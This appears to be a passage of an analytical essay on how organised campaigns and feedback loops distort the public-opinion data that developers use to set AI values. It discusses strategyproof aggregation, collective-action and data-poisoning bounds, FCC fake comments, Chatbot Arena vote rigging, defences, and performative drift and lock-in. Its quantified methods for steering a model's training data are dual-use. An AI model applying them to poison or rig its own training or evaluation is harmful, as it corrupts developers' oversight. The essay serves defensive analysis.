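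The median limits the influence of extreme answers, but a campaign can still move it by supplying many answers. A campaign with a share α of the sample can push the median no higher than the 0.5/(1 − α) percentile of the sincere answers, which is the 56th percentile for α = 10%. The 50th and 56th percentiles are close together when views are spread evenly along the scale, but they can be at opposite ends when the public is divided.

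Moulin's version of the median, which adds evenly spaced fixed numbers to the answers before taking the median, is more resistant to campaigns. In a large sample, its result is the point x at which the share of answers above x equals x. A campaign changes the share of answers above any point by at most α, so it can move the result by at most α.

| Sincere views and campaign | Mean | Median | Median with evenly spaced fixed numbers |
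|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 0.8; 10% of sample answers 1 | 0.400 → 0.460 | 0.400 → 0.444 | 0.444 → 0.471 |
| 52% at 0.2 and 48% at 0.8; 5% of sample answers 1 | 0.488 → 0.514 | 0.200 → 0.800 | 0.480 → 0.506 |

The mean also moves by at most α, but it rewards individuals for exaggerating. A developer who expects campaigns on a divisive question therefore has good reason to use the fixed numbers.

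With single-peaked preferences, people already in the sample can't gain from coordinated lies under either version of the median, because at least one of the liars would move the result away from her own view. A campaign can succeed against these rules only by adding answers that would not otherwise be in the sample, so the developer's main defence is to control who takes part.

### Small groups and rare questions

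A small campaign can dominate a single question if its members concentrate on it. Suppose 1,000 people each review 15 of the 986 prompts in OpenAI's exercise, which gives each prompt about 15 reviews. If participants could choose their prompts, 20 organised people could all pick the same one and outnumber its other reviewers, although they make up only 2% of participants. If the developer assigned prompts at random, on average fewer than one of the 20 would see that prompt. Random assignment takes little effort, but developers lose its protection when they let people browse for questions that interest them.

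In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues developed a theory of how such concentration affects a trained model. In their framework, a firm trains a model on people's data, and a fraction α of those people agree on a rule for altering the data they supply. The group might want a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to associate a signal with a chosen label. For example, freelancers might add an unusual symbol to their résumés and label those résumés "web developer". The group's success is the proportion of new résumés that the classifier labels "web developer" once the symbol is added. The critical mass is the smallest α that achieves a given level of success.

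Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, give a bound that, for a single group facing the best possible classifier, reduces to

success ≥ 1 − ξ · Δ · (1 − α)/α

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ measures how much more strongly ordinary data support the best competing label than the group's label, and it is at most 1. All of the group's data contain the signal. The classifier chooses the label with more weight at each point, so if the signal is rare in ordinary data, even a small group can get its label chosen at almost every point that has the signal.

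If the signal occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data and Δ is 1, a group making up 1% of the sample is guaranteed about 90% success. If the signal occurs in 5% of ordinary data, the group needs to be a third of the sample for the same guarantee. An imperfect classifier weakens these guarantees slightly, from 90% to 88% if the error parameter is 0.05. In a 2024 revision, Hardt and colleagues corrected how their analysis treats this error.

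They tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 to train a language model that predicts skills. When the group could change both the text and the labels, it controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the training data. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés in its target category, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, it could not reliably make its target the model's top prediction.

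Training the model for longer, so that it fit the data better, made it easier for the group to steer. Randomising some of the other labels also helped the group by weakening the evidence it had to overcome. Survey respondents who answer without a settled view may have a similar effect, leaving a campaign with less sincere opinion to outweigh on the questions people have thought about least.

Résumé classifiers and reward models differ, which limits the comparison, but with either one, a group that supplies most of the data on a rare subject can decide what the model learns about it. A developer should therefore report the share of judgments a campaign could supply on each topic, not only across the whole sample.

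For models that minimise a convex loss, meaning one whose graph has no false valleys, Hardt and colleagues also calculate the share a group needs to obtain exactly the model it wants:

α = g₀ / (g₀ + g₁)

where g₀ is how strongly ordinary data pull the fit away from the target, and g₁ is how strongly the group's data pull it the other way. For the mean, these are just distances. If the sincere mean is 0.40, the target is 0.46 and the group answers 1, then g₀ is 0.06, g₁ is 0.54 and α is 10%, as in the first example.

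*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) finds that a group's success depends on its number of members as well as its share of the total, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable. Members can pool their data to estimate what everyone else's looks like, and a larger pool gives a better estimate. By a standard statistical bound, 100 members can estimate a proportion to within about 0.12, and 10,000 to within about 0.012, with one-sided 95% confidence. A 1% group has 100 members in a sample of 10,000 and 10,000 in a sample of a million. Enlarging the sample helps against a campaign of fixed size, but not against one that grows in proportion.

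### Several campaigns at once

A controversial exercise would probably attract more than one campaign. Battiloro and colleagues add a penalty for rival campaigns to the formula. The penalty is the rivals' combined share divided by the group's own share, multiplied by the fraction of the rivals' data that falls on the group's signal. Groups with the same target don't count as rivals.

A rival group can weaken the guarantee of 90% success for the group of 1%. If the rival also has 1% of the sample and a tenth of its data falls on the first group's signal, the guarantee drops to 80%. If the rival has 5% of the sample and the same overlap, it drops to 41%. If two equal groups use exactly the same signal for different goals, neither has any guarantee, though one of them may still succeed.

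Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, show that allies add to one another's strength, whereas in the 2025 formula they only do no harm. Suppose four groups each have 2% of the data, and a group needs more than 3% to outweigh ordinary data and sampling error. If all four attach the same label to the same signal, they act like one group of 8% and succeed. If their signals are unrelated, each has only its own 2% and falls short. If they attach different labels to the same signal, they work against one another and none is guaranteed to succeed.

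In simulations where four groups together controlled 40% of 500,000 records, the average guaranteed success was 0.97 when groups of similar size sought the same label and nearly zero when they sought different ones. Battiloro and colleagues also trained real classifiers on synthetic and US Census data edited by two groups. One type of classifier met the guarantee in all 60 configurations, and a simpler type met it in 58. But in 17 of the 60, the guarantee was so weak that no result could have violated it.

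Campaigns can unintentionally interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups that used different symbols and wanted different labels. Each group succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone, but success could drop to nearly 25% when both were active. The software that prepares text for the model had treated the two unfamiliar symbols as identical, so the model received conflicting labels for what looked like the same symbol. In one such pairing, one group needed nearly twice as many participants as the other to succeed.

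A developer would be mistaken to rely on opposing campaigns cancelling out. One may be larger than the other, and even equal campaigns dilute everyone else's answers. If 90% of sincere respondents favour one option, but two equal and opposing campaigns together supply 80% of the sample, that option gets only 58% of the responses.

### Campaigns on record

Something similar happened in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York attorney general's investigation found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

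Both sides had inflated their numbers. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal. One 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million on the same side. That left about 4 million comments. If 90% of those had opposed repeal, a simple count of all the comments would have shown about 59% opposed.

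The industry paid about 50 cents for each fake comment. At that price, adding 53 fake answers to 1,000 sincere ones, enough to make up 5% of the sample, would cost about $26. A recruited panel is harder to enter than an open comment form, so the real cost would be higher, but even a hundred times as much, about $2,600, would be trivial for a company with a stake in how a popular AI behaves.

According to Arbel, the industry group's internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. The group had hired marketing companies, which copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that the people listed had agreed to take part. One company used information from a data breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4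 million and change their practices.

Public votes comparing AI models can also be manipulated. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two responses from unnamed models, and the site ranks models by these votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulates attempts to promote one model. In an idealised setting, strategies that used votes on all pairs of models raised the target's rank about twice as far as those that used only votes on pairs including the target. Other simulations covered harder conditions, such as mistakes in guessing which model wrote a response and genuine users voting at the same time. The simulations measure how far a campaign could get, but not how often anyone has tried.

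Votes on pairs that don't include the target can still affect its ranking, because a Bradley–Terry fit estimates all the scores together. A rival's score falls when it loses to a third model. A campaign to sway a reward model could use the same tactic, much as A's supporters buried B in the Borda example.

Invented respondents can now also get into surveys that recruit their participants. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that AI-generated respondents can pass the quality checks that survey researchers use to screen out bots and careless answers. One operator could therefore pose as many panel members. A genuine member who isn't part of any campaign might also let an AI answer for her.

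None of these cases involved setting an AI's values. They show that people will pay to distort a public consultation, and that rankings and online surveys are technically vulnerable, but not how often developers should expect such campaigns. If AI-generated respondents can pass a developer's checks, an apparently clean dataset isn't good evidence that no campaign took place.

### Random invitations and identity checks

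Open enrolment lets an organisation decide how many of its members to send. If 1,000 people answer an open call and an organisation then sends 5,000 members, they make up 83% of the sample. If the developer instead invites 1,000 people at random from a country with 250 million adults, and everyone invited responds, the chance that the sample includes any of those 5,000 members is about 2%.

In practice, many people ignore invitations, but members of a campaign are likely to respond. Suppose 1% of the public belongs to a movement, all of its members respond when invited, and only 10% of other people do. The movement then supplies 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, of the answers. To limit this, the developer has to pay for reminders and incentives that persuade uninterested people to take part. Random invitation also requires a list of the population to draw from. Members of a commercial panel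 volunteered to join, so the panel can't serve as that list.

A less obvious drawback of random invitation is that it excludes people with relevant knowledge who would have volunteered. Someone who has studied how chatbots affect teenagers, for example, has almost no chance of being invited. A developer can let volunteers suggest questions or arguments and reserve the final vote for the random sample.

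Identity checks can stop one person from answering many times, but they have to establish that the named person is the one answering. A check that only confirmed that each name belonged to a real person would have passed many of the fake net-neutrality comments, because the marketing companies had copied real names and addresses. Even the stronger check would not stop a campaign of real members, or people who rent out their verified accounts.

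The checks also deter some honest people more than others. Some lack the right documents, and others don't want their name attached to an opinion about religion or sex. In the earlier example, 52% of the public want a weight of 0.2 and 48% want 0.8. If an identity check deters 12% of the first group and 4% of the second, the groups shrink to 45.8% and 46.1% of the original sample, and the median jumps to 0.8. The check would then do as much damage as the 5% campaign. A developer should run a pilot in which some participants face the check and others don't, and compare the two groups' answers.

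### Trimming, reweighting and bridging

Some defences work on the answers after the developer has collected them. One is to trim the extremes before averaging. In the first example, a campaign supplied 10% of the sample and answered 1. Trimming 10% from each end removes all of the campaign's answers, but it also removes the sincere answers below 0.09. The mean is then 0.44, compared with 0.46 without trimming and 0.40 without the campaign, so trimming removes only about a quarter of the campaign's effect. It also discards the answers of people who sincerely hold views near the ends of the scale.

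Reweighting adjusts the sample to match the population. If a campaign recruits mainly young men, for example, the developer can reduce the weight of young men's answers until they count for no more than their share of the public. This limits the campaign's influence, but it also reduces the weight of answers from young men who had nothing to do with it.

A campaign that invents respondents can exploit reweighting by having them claim to belong to groups that rarely answer. Suppose a community makes up 10% of the public, but only 20 of 1,000 respondents say they belong to it. The developer corrects for this by counting each of them five times. If 10 of the 20 are fake, 1% of the sample now has 5% of the influence, which was enough to flip the median in the divided public. Limiting how much any answer can count reduces this risk but leaves the community underrepresented.

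Another approach, often called bridging, is to accept only statements that win support in groups that usually disagree, as Anthropic did with its two Polis groups. A campaign based in one group can't get a statement accepted by adding votes there.

However, bridging makes it easier to block a statement. Suppose the two groups have 700 and 300 members, and a statement needs 60% support in each. It has 90% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller, or 84% overall. If 51 campaigners, about 5% of all participants, are placed in the smaller group and vote against the statement, support there drops to 210 out of 351, just under 60%. The statement then fails even though about 80% of all participants support it. Software like Polis groups people by how they vote, so campaigners may be placed in the smaller group simply by agreeing with its members on other issues.

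If the developer falls back on a rule its employees wrote when a statement fails, a group that likes the existing rule only has to block changes. The developer could reduce this risk by defining the opinion groups in advance from a separate random sample, though this would require another survey.

### Detecting coordinated answers

Software can search for respondents who use similar wording, answer at the same times or agree with one another unusually often. In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier point out that investigators caught the fake net-neutrality comments because they were relatively crude, and warn that AI can generate large numbers of comments that seem genuine. Checks on wording will therefore probably become less useful. Patterns across many answers are harder to disguise, because a campaign has to push the answers in some direction to have any effect.

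Honest people also resemble one another, and this produces false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 respondents belong to a campaign. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

- it flags 18 of the 20 campaigners;
- it flags 49 of the 980 others;
- only 18 of the 67 flagged respondents, or 27%, belong to the campaign.

If the developer deletes all 67, it excludes 49 sincere people to remove 18 campaigners. Those 49 probably have something in common, since the detector measures similarity. They might attend the same churches or follow the same commentators. If they share a view on the question, deleting them could distort the result more than the campaign did.

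The total number of flags is better evidence of a campaign than any single flag. With no campaign, the detector would flag about 50 people, and the total would usually fall between about 36 and 64. A total of 67 is therefore some evidence of a campaign, even though most of the flagged people are innocent. This inference holds only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate for this population and false alarms are independent of each other, which they won't be if they come from the same few communities.

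A safer use of the detector is to decide whom to contact again. Interviewers could ask the 67 flagged respondents, along with a random group of unflagged ones, to explain their answers. This takes staff time and tries some participants' patience, but it avoids removing people just because they agree with their neighbours. The developer can also calculate the result with and without the flagged answers. If both results lead to the same decision, the developer doesn't need to establish who was genuine.

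### Privacy noise

A developer can also limit how much any one person's data affect the trained model. Differential privacy, which was designed to keep a model from revealing personal data, guarantees such a limit mathematically. It requires that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger protection. To provide this guarantee, the training program caps how far each example can push the model at each step and then adds random noise.

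Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested how this affects organised groups. They trained models on résumés, two sets of images and a bank's marketing records, with ε between 1 and 15, and compared these with models trained without privacy protection. In all four datasets, stronger privacy raised the share of the data that a group needed for near-perfect success. According to their theory, this happens because the cap weakens the group's pull on the model and the noise pushes the model away from any target, including the group's.

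The cap and the noise that provide this protection also interfere with what the model learns from everybody else. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't block a sizeable group this way without making its model uncompetitive. They also cite evidence that private training can reduce accuracy for minorities, whose sincere answers, like a campaign's signal, are rare in the data.

The guarantee is also much weaker for groups than for individuals. For k people, the factor grows to e^(kε). If ε is 1, one person can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, but for ten people the limit is about 22,000, which is no real restriction. If the developer only needs an average, adding noise that averages zero doesn't protect against bias, because it makes the result less precise but leaves the campaign's expected effect at 0.06. Privacy noise is worth adding to protect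 privacy, and some resistance to small campaigns is a side benefit.

### Mobilisation and deception

Many people would object to treating organised participation as an attack. Unions, churches and parties urge their members to voice their opinions, and most democracies regard this as healthy. Much of the research on collective action takes the same view. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes work to improve conditions for gig workers and gain exposure for underrepresented musicians. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studies listeners who add a song to their playlists so that a streaming service will recommend it more often, and it contrasts their authentic participation with artificial and sometimes malicious attacks. Karan and colleagues argue that calling such groups "attackers" assumes the system deserves defending.

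This objection is right about the participants. A person who answers sincerely because her union asked her to has done nothing wrong, and a developer has no good reason to delete her answer. But recruits like her can still make a sample unrepresentative. If 53 sincere recruits join the 1,000 people in the divided example, the sample's median moves from 0.2 to 0.8 while the public's stays at 0.2. The developer would then be wrong to present 0.8 as what the public wants. The fault lies in how the developer drew the sample, and inviting people at random corrects it without punishing anyone.

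A developer's most basic test for deception is whether each answer comes from a separate person who agreed to give it. The fake comments on both sides of the net-neutrality debate failed this test, including those from the 19-year-old, regardless of what share of the public agreed with him.

A second test is whether the respondent believes her answer. An interviewer can ask her to explain it, or ask a related question that the campaign would not have prepared her for. Someone whose real answer is 0.6 but who answers 1 on instruction fails this test. Someone who exaggerates on her own initiative fails it too, so an answer can be false without a campaign. The freelancers in the résumé experiments would be real people with a genuine interest, but their labels would be false. Hardt and colleagues consider such tactics legitimate because the platform's aims conflict with the workers'. That defence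 is weaker when an exercise is meant to find out what people think.

It also matters whether the organiser is open about its role. The broadband campaign hid the industry's involvement to look like a grassroots movement. But secrecy alone doesn't prove bad faith. Workers who organise against an employer may fear retaliation, and Solanki and colleagues count the exposure of members among the burdens a group faces. A developer could ask organisers to identify themselves and their funders to an independent auditor rather than to the public.

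Failing these tests matters less if the developer reads answers for their arguments instead of counting them. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* argues that the reaction to fake comments is overwrought and misconceives this kind of consultation, though it finds nothing good in the fakes. An agency has to consider the points people raise, and a million copies of one comment raise no more points than a single copy. OpenAI's exercise partly worked this way, since its staff reviewed proposed changes before adopting any. However, this means employees decide which arguments are good. A reward model has no such review stage, so each extra copy adds to the score.

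A developer that wants to hear from organised groups without letting them set the result can collect their answers separately and publish the results with and without them. In the divided example, it would report a median of 0.2 among the people it invited and 0.8 once the volunteers are included. Before collecting any answers, it would have to say which of the two it will train on.

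## What happens when opinions are sampled again after deployment

Even if a developer keeps campaigns out of its sample, it can get a distorted answer the second time it asks, because people have been using the AI in the meantime and it may have changed their sincere views. This is called performativity, which means that deploying a model changes the data the developer later uses to judge or retrain it. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and three colleagues, gave the idea a mathematical framework. In one of its examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default.

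### From a model to the data it produces

The framework maps each model to the data the developer would collect after deploying it. Let θ stand for the numbers that define the model and D(θ) for that data. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. Here, θ could be the weight an AI puts on equality, and D(θ) could be the answers to a survey of people who have lived with that AI for a while.

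Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly model θ fits an answer z. Retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over answers z drawn from D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data collected after its deployment returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each candidate model is scored on the data its own deployment would produce. A developer can find a stable model by retraining until the model stops changing. To find an optimal one, the developer would have to know how people would respond to models that were never deployed.

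The stable model and the optimal model can differ, as a coin-tossing example in the paper shows. To apply the example to opinion, suppose a model predicts how many people will approve of two kinds of response. Without the AI, 70% would approve of the first kind and 30% of the second. For every 10 points the prediction is above or below 50%, approval moves 2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% for the first kind, and 75% then approve. The optimal model predicts 83%, and 77% then approve.

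The optimal model therefore overstates approval, yet its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it pushes people closer to unanimity, which makes each of them easier to predict. "Optimal" in this framework means accurate after deployment.

### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

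ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model. If raising the AI's weight by 0.1 shifts everybody's answer by 0.08, ε is 0.8. The curvature γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. The flatter the loss, the further a small change in the data can move the best fit. The smoothness constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

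Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the condition requires εβ/γ < 1. For a single number θ fitted by squared error, (z − θ)², the slope is 2(θ − z), so β and γ are both 2 and the condition becomes ε < 1.

If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. Suppose people react against the AI, so that everyone answers 0 when its weight on equality is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A developer that starts with a weight of 0 collects answers of 1 and retrains the AI to a weight of 1. People then answer 0, the next retraining returns the weight to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable model exists because public opinion jumps at 1/2, which makes its sensitivity to the AI's weight unlimited.

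The theorem also assumes that the developer sees the whole population's answers. If the developer sees only a finite sample, the guarantee requires ε to be less than half of γ/β, and retraining gets only close to the stable model.

### A small slant and a long way to drift

Suppose the public's average view, unaided by any AI, is that equality should have a weight of b = 0.4. The developer trains the AI on this figure. People then use the AI, and the next survey finds an average of

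(1 − s)·b + s·(w + d)

Here w is the weight the AI currently gives equality, and s is how far people follow the AI, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they adopt its view entirely). The slant d is a small bias in how the AI presents its view, such as giving the arguments for equality first. With d = 0.05, an AI that gives equality a weight of 0.40 appears to give it 0.45.

The sensitivity is s, so retraining converges for any s below 1. Setting the new average equal to w gives the stable weight:

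w = b + s·d / (1 − s)

With d = 0.05, that is 0.45 at s = 0.5, 0.60 at s = 0.8 and 0.85 at s = 0.9. The first rounds at s = 0.8 look harmless:

| Round | AI's weight | Average answer in the next survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.498 |
| 4 | 0.498 | 0.518 |
| 5 | 0.518 | 0.534 |
| 10 | 0.573 | 0.579 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Each change is 80% of the one before. By the tenth round, the AI and the public differ by less than 0.01, and the developer could truthfully report that its model matches public opinion almost perfectly. But people would have chosen 0.40 without the AI. If the slant had been −0.05, the AI and the public would have settled at 0.20, again in full agreement, so agreement shows only that their positions have stopped changing.

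The drift requires a slant, d, as well as influence. If d is zero, the weight returns to 0.40 for any s below 1, even if the developer starts with a badly chosen weight. If d is not zero and s is below 1, the shift equals d multiplied by s/(1 − s), so a slant of 0.05 produces a shift of 0.05, 0.20 or 0.45 in the three cases. At s = 1 the multiplier is infinite, and the same slant raises the weight by 0.05 a round until it reaches the end of the scale. If s = 1 and there is no slant, the weight stays where the developer first set it.

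Choosing a strategyproof rule such as the median does not help. If each person's answer follows the formula, everyone answers sincerely but their opinions have shifted, so the median moves exactly as the mean does. Looking for the performatively optimal model would not help either, since in this example it is also 0.60. Both stability and optimality depend on how well a model fits the answers people give after using it, and b has no special role in either.

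The example also assumes, optimistically, that people's original views continue to influence their answers. The share 1 − s pulls every answer back towards 0.4 in every round. This matches a condition of the 2020 framework, in which the same model must produce the same data whenever the developer deploys it. If people instead forget their original opinion and begin each round from their latest one, the average rises by s·d = 0.04 every round instead of settling, and reaches 1 after 15 rounds.

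### Preferences that follow the output

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie et al., 2026) studies a loop of this kind. A generative model offers users several outputs, and they pick the one they prefer, with probabilities given by a generalised Bradley–Terry formula. The developer trains the next model on their picks. Meanwhile, users' preferences move part of the way towards the new model's average output.

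When the developer trains only on these picks, any possible output can become the only one the model produces. Wei and colleagues prove that this "winner lock-in" happens when an output starts with a large enough advantage both in the model and in people's preferences. The proof covers starting points already close to that outcome, but a small calculation suggests that even a slight lead can grow.

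Suppose there are two kinds of output, A and B, with unrelated features. Users see many candidates at a time and have no preference at first, but their preferences move halfway towards the model's output each round. The parameter for the sharpness of choice is set to 1. If A starts at 55% of the outputs, it reaches 61% after four rounds of retraining and 95% after ten. If A had started at 45%, B would have taken over in the same way, so the starting share determines the winner despite users' original indifference.

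Wei and colleagues also prove that the outcome no longer depends on the starting point if the developer mixes in enough reference data, meaning data from a fixed source outside the loop. The amount needed is less clear. One of their bounds limits how much one round of user choices can magnify a difference between two models. It allows a factor of 6 even when users choose at random, although random choices magnify nothing. A guarantee based on this bound would therefore require far more reference data than a real system probably needs.

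### Confidence that feeds on itself

People can also lose their original view by becoming too sure of the shared one. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that AI systems and their users reinforce one another's beliefs until the whole population settles on a false belief and stops responding to evidence. The paper presents a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

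The model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Every round, each of these N agents makes a new, noisy observation of the number. The AI learns what each person believes, and each person learns what the AI believes, but the people do not talk to one another. Each agent combines its own observations with the beliefs it learns about, and gives more weight to whatever seems more certain.

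Trust determines how much of another agent's certainty counts. The AI's trust in each person is λ1, which represents how strongly it learns from human preferences. Each person's trust in the AI is λ2. A trust of 0.1 means taking the other's stated confidence at a tenth of its face value. From one round to the next,

a person's confidence = confidence from her own observations + λ2 · (the AI's confidence)

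the AI's confidence = confidence from its own observations + (N − 1) · λ1 · (a person's confidence)

The error is counting the same evidence twice. A person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although her own belief contributed to it. The AI then treats her updated belief as new information. Each pass from the people to the AI and back multiplies the double-counted confidence by (N − 1)·λ1·λ2.

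If this product is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's belief approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while confidence from observations grows only linearly. New observations soon have almost no effect, and beliefs settle wherever the noise in the first rounds left them. In the earlier example, this means s gradually rises towards 1.

With 100 people and trust of 0.11 in both directions, multiplying the three numbers gives a product of 1.21. A trip takes two rounds, so the echo grows by 10% a round. After 100 rounds, the echo has grown about 14,000-fold, while the confidence from observations has grown 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues ran the equations 15 times at each of three values of the product. At 0.9, the runs converged on the truth. At 1.0, they tended towards it but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value. The proof also extends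 to trust that varies between people and changes slowly over time.

As printed, the theorem is about each agent's private estimate, but that estimate is a plain average of the agent's own observations and approaches the truth regardless of trust. The result makes sense only for the combined belief, which is what the proof covers. Under the theorem, beliefs have zero probability of converging exactly on the truth, but they could still end up close to it. For example, a population whose beliefs froze at 0.401 when the truth was 0.400 would satisfy the theorem.

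Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a weak condition, since with 100 people it takes trust of only a little over 0.1 on each side. They acknowledge that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows. If an AI with millions of users gives the whole public together the weight of one person, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ2. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. These trust levels are inputs to the model, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

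### A hundred simulated believers

The simulation by Qiu and colleagues used 100 agents, each played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents began with opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round, every agent consulted an "authority" that it had been told to regard as an expert, then updated its opinion. The authority was actually the same language model, and it had learned its views from the agents.

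On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, and the pattern held across 8 runs. On the topic of Ginsburg, the agents started divided, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were close to 0.9.

The instructions probably contributed to the convergence. They told the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, which ruled out any compromise that nobody already held. They told the agents to state a belief in under ten words, take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex, which left them little room to stay in the middle or disagree in detail. The agents also received no evidence from outside the group, which Qiu and colleagues suggest adding in later simulations. The experiment shows that a loop can produce convergence among language models told to defer, but not whether people would converge or how quickly.

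### Traces in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues analyzed real conversations from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They used language models to extract more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad clusters near the root. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

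Their main measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest shared cluster typically contained 1,000 concepts.

The researchers first asked whether diversity fell over time. For value-laden concepts, it fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, it fell for both groups. Part of the difference might come from users moving certain kinds of work from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a gap on value-laden subjects.

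They then examined the site's switches to new model versions. A new version has learned from more recent human data, so if the loop is real, the trend in diversity should bend downwards at each switch. On the main measure, it did so at all three switches for which they had data. The finding for the last version of GPT-3.5 was fragile, because other measures showed no significant change and one pointed weakly towards more diversity. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that diversity fell after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

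Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occur. They have only three dates, and other things may have changed around the same time. A new version may also be better at particular tasks, leading people to bring it a narrower range of requests without changing their opinions. The concepts in someone's messages show what she asked about, not necessarily what she believes. It is also not known whether OpenAI trained the new versions on conversations like these. To address these problems, Qiu and colleagues propose a randomised experiment, which would be easiest for a company with its own chatbot to run.

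### Facts and values

The lock-in theorem concerns a number with a true value that everyone observes, such as the age of a rock, so a population that settles on a different value is mistaken. The proper weight on equality may not be such a number. People who disagree about it may not be making noisy observations of one answer, and in that case the population cannot be mistaken in the theorem's sense.

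The arithmetic of confidence still applies whether or not a question has a correct answer. Suppose each person's "observations" are occasions when she thinks a question through for herself or meets a case that tests her view. Above the threshold, these occasions no longer affect what she believes, so the developer would be collecting repetitions of opinions from the first few rounds. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts can object to this as much as someone who thinks there are, because people's own reflection no longer shapes their views.

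Double counting is harder to apply as a concept to values than to facts. Treating an echo of an earlier opinion as new evidence for a factual claim is plainly an error. But a person may go along with a shared view about values because she wants to live on agreed terms with others, and that isn't a mistake. She would be mistaken, though, if she took the AI's confidence as a sign that many people had reached the view independently.

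Loss of diversity is also weaker evidence of harm when the subject is values. Opinion on slavery is much less diverse than it was in 1800, and few people regret that change. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, which suggests that a better test than counting opinions is whether people still change their answers when given a good new argument or an unfamiliar case.

### Stability without a single model

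Their model and the earlier examples all make assumptions about how people respond to an AI. Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop these assumptions in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They prove that a developer can always reach a form of stability by deploying a random mixture of models, however strongly or abruptly people react.

The developer needs a training method whose average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Researchers call this gap "regret", which here does not refer to gains from misreporting. Methods with low regret have long existed, and they work even against an adversary who picks each round's data after seeing the model, so they also work when the public reacts to the AI. If the developer then uses all its past models in random rotation, no single replacement would fit the resulting data noticeably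 better.

When the loss is strongly curved, retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest, lets the weights settle even if the public always reacts against the AI. If the first answers are 1, the successive weights are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, approaching 1/2. Retraining on only the latest data would make them jump between 0 and 1.

In the example with the slant, pooling answers from all the surveys slows the drift but does not change where it ends. If every survey is the same size and the first took place before deployment, ten rounds of retraining at s = 0.8 bring the weight to 0.47 with pooling and to 0.58 when the developer uses only the latest answers. With more rounds, both weights approach 0.60.

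The guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. For a single number between 0 and 1 under squared error, the bound on the gap after T rounds is (ln T + 1)/T, which is 0.33 after 10 rounds and 0.056 after 100. A developer that surveyed the public every three months would need 25 years to complete 100 rounds. The developer might also struggle to defend a mixture to its users if two people asking the same question can get AIs with different values.

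Farina and Perdomo extend the result to people whose answers depend on every model they have used, which includes the public that forgets its original view. Stability then means only that no unchanging model would have fitted the whole record better on average, and opinions may still be changing. They also cite worst cases from earlier work in which a stable solution has the highest possible loss on the data it produces, so stability does not guarantee even a good fit.

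### What survives strong influence

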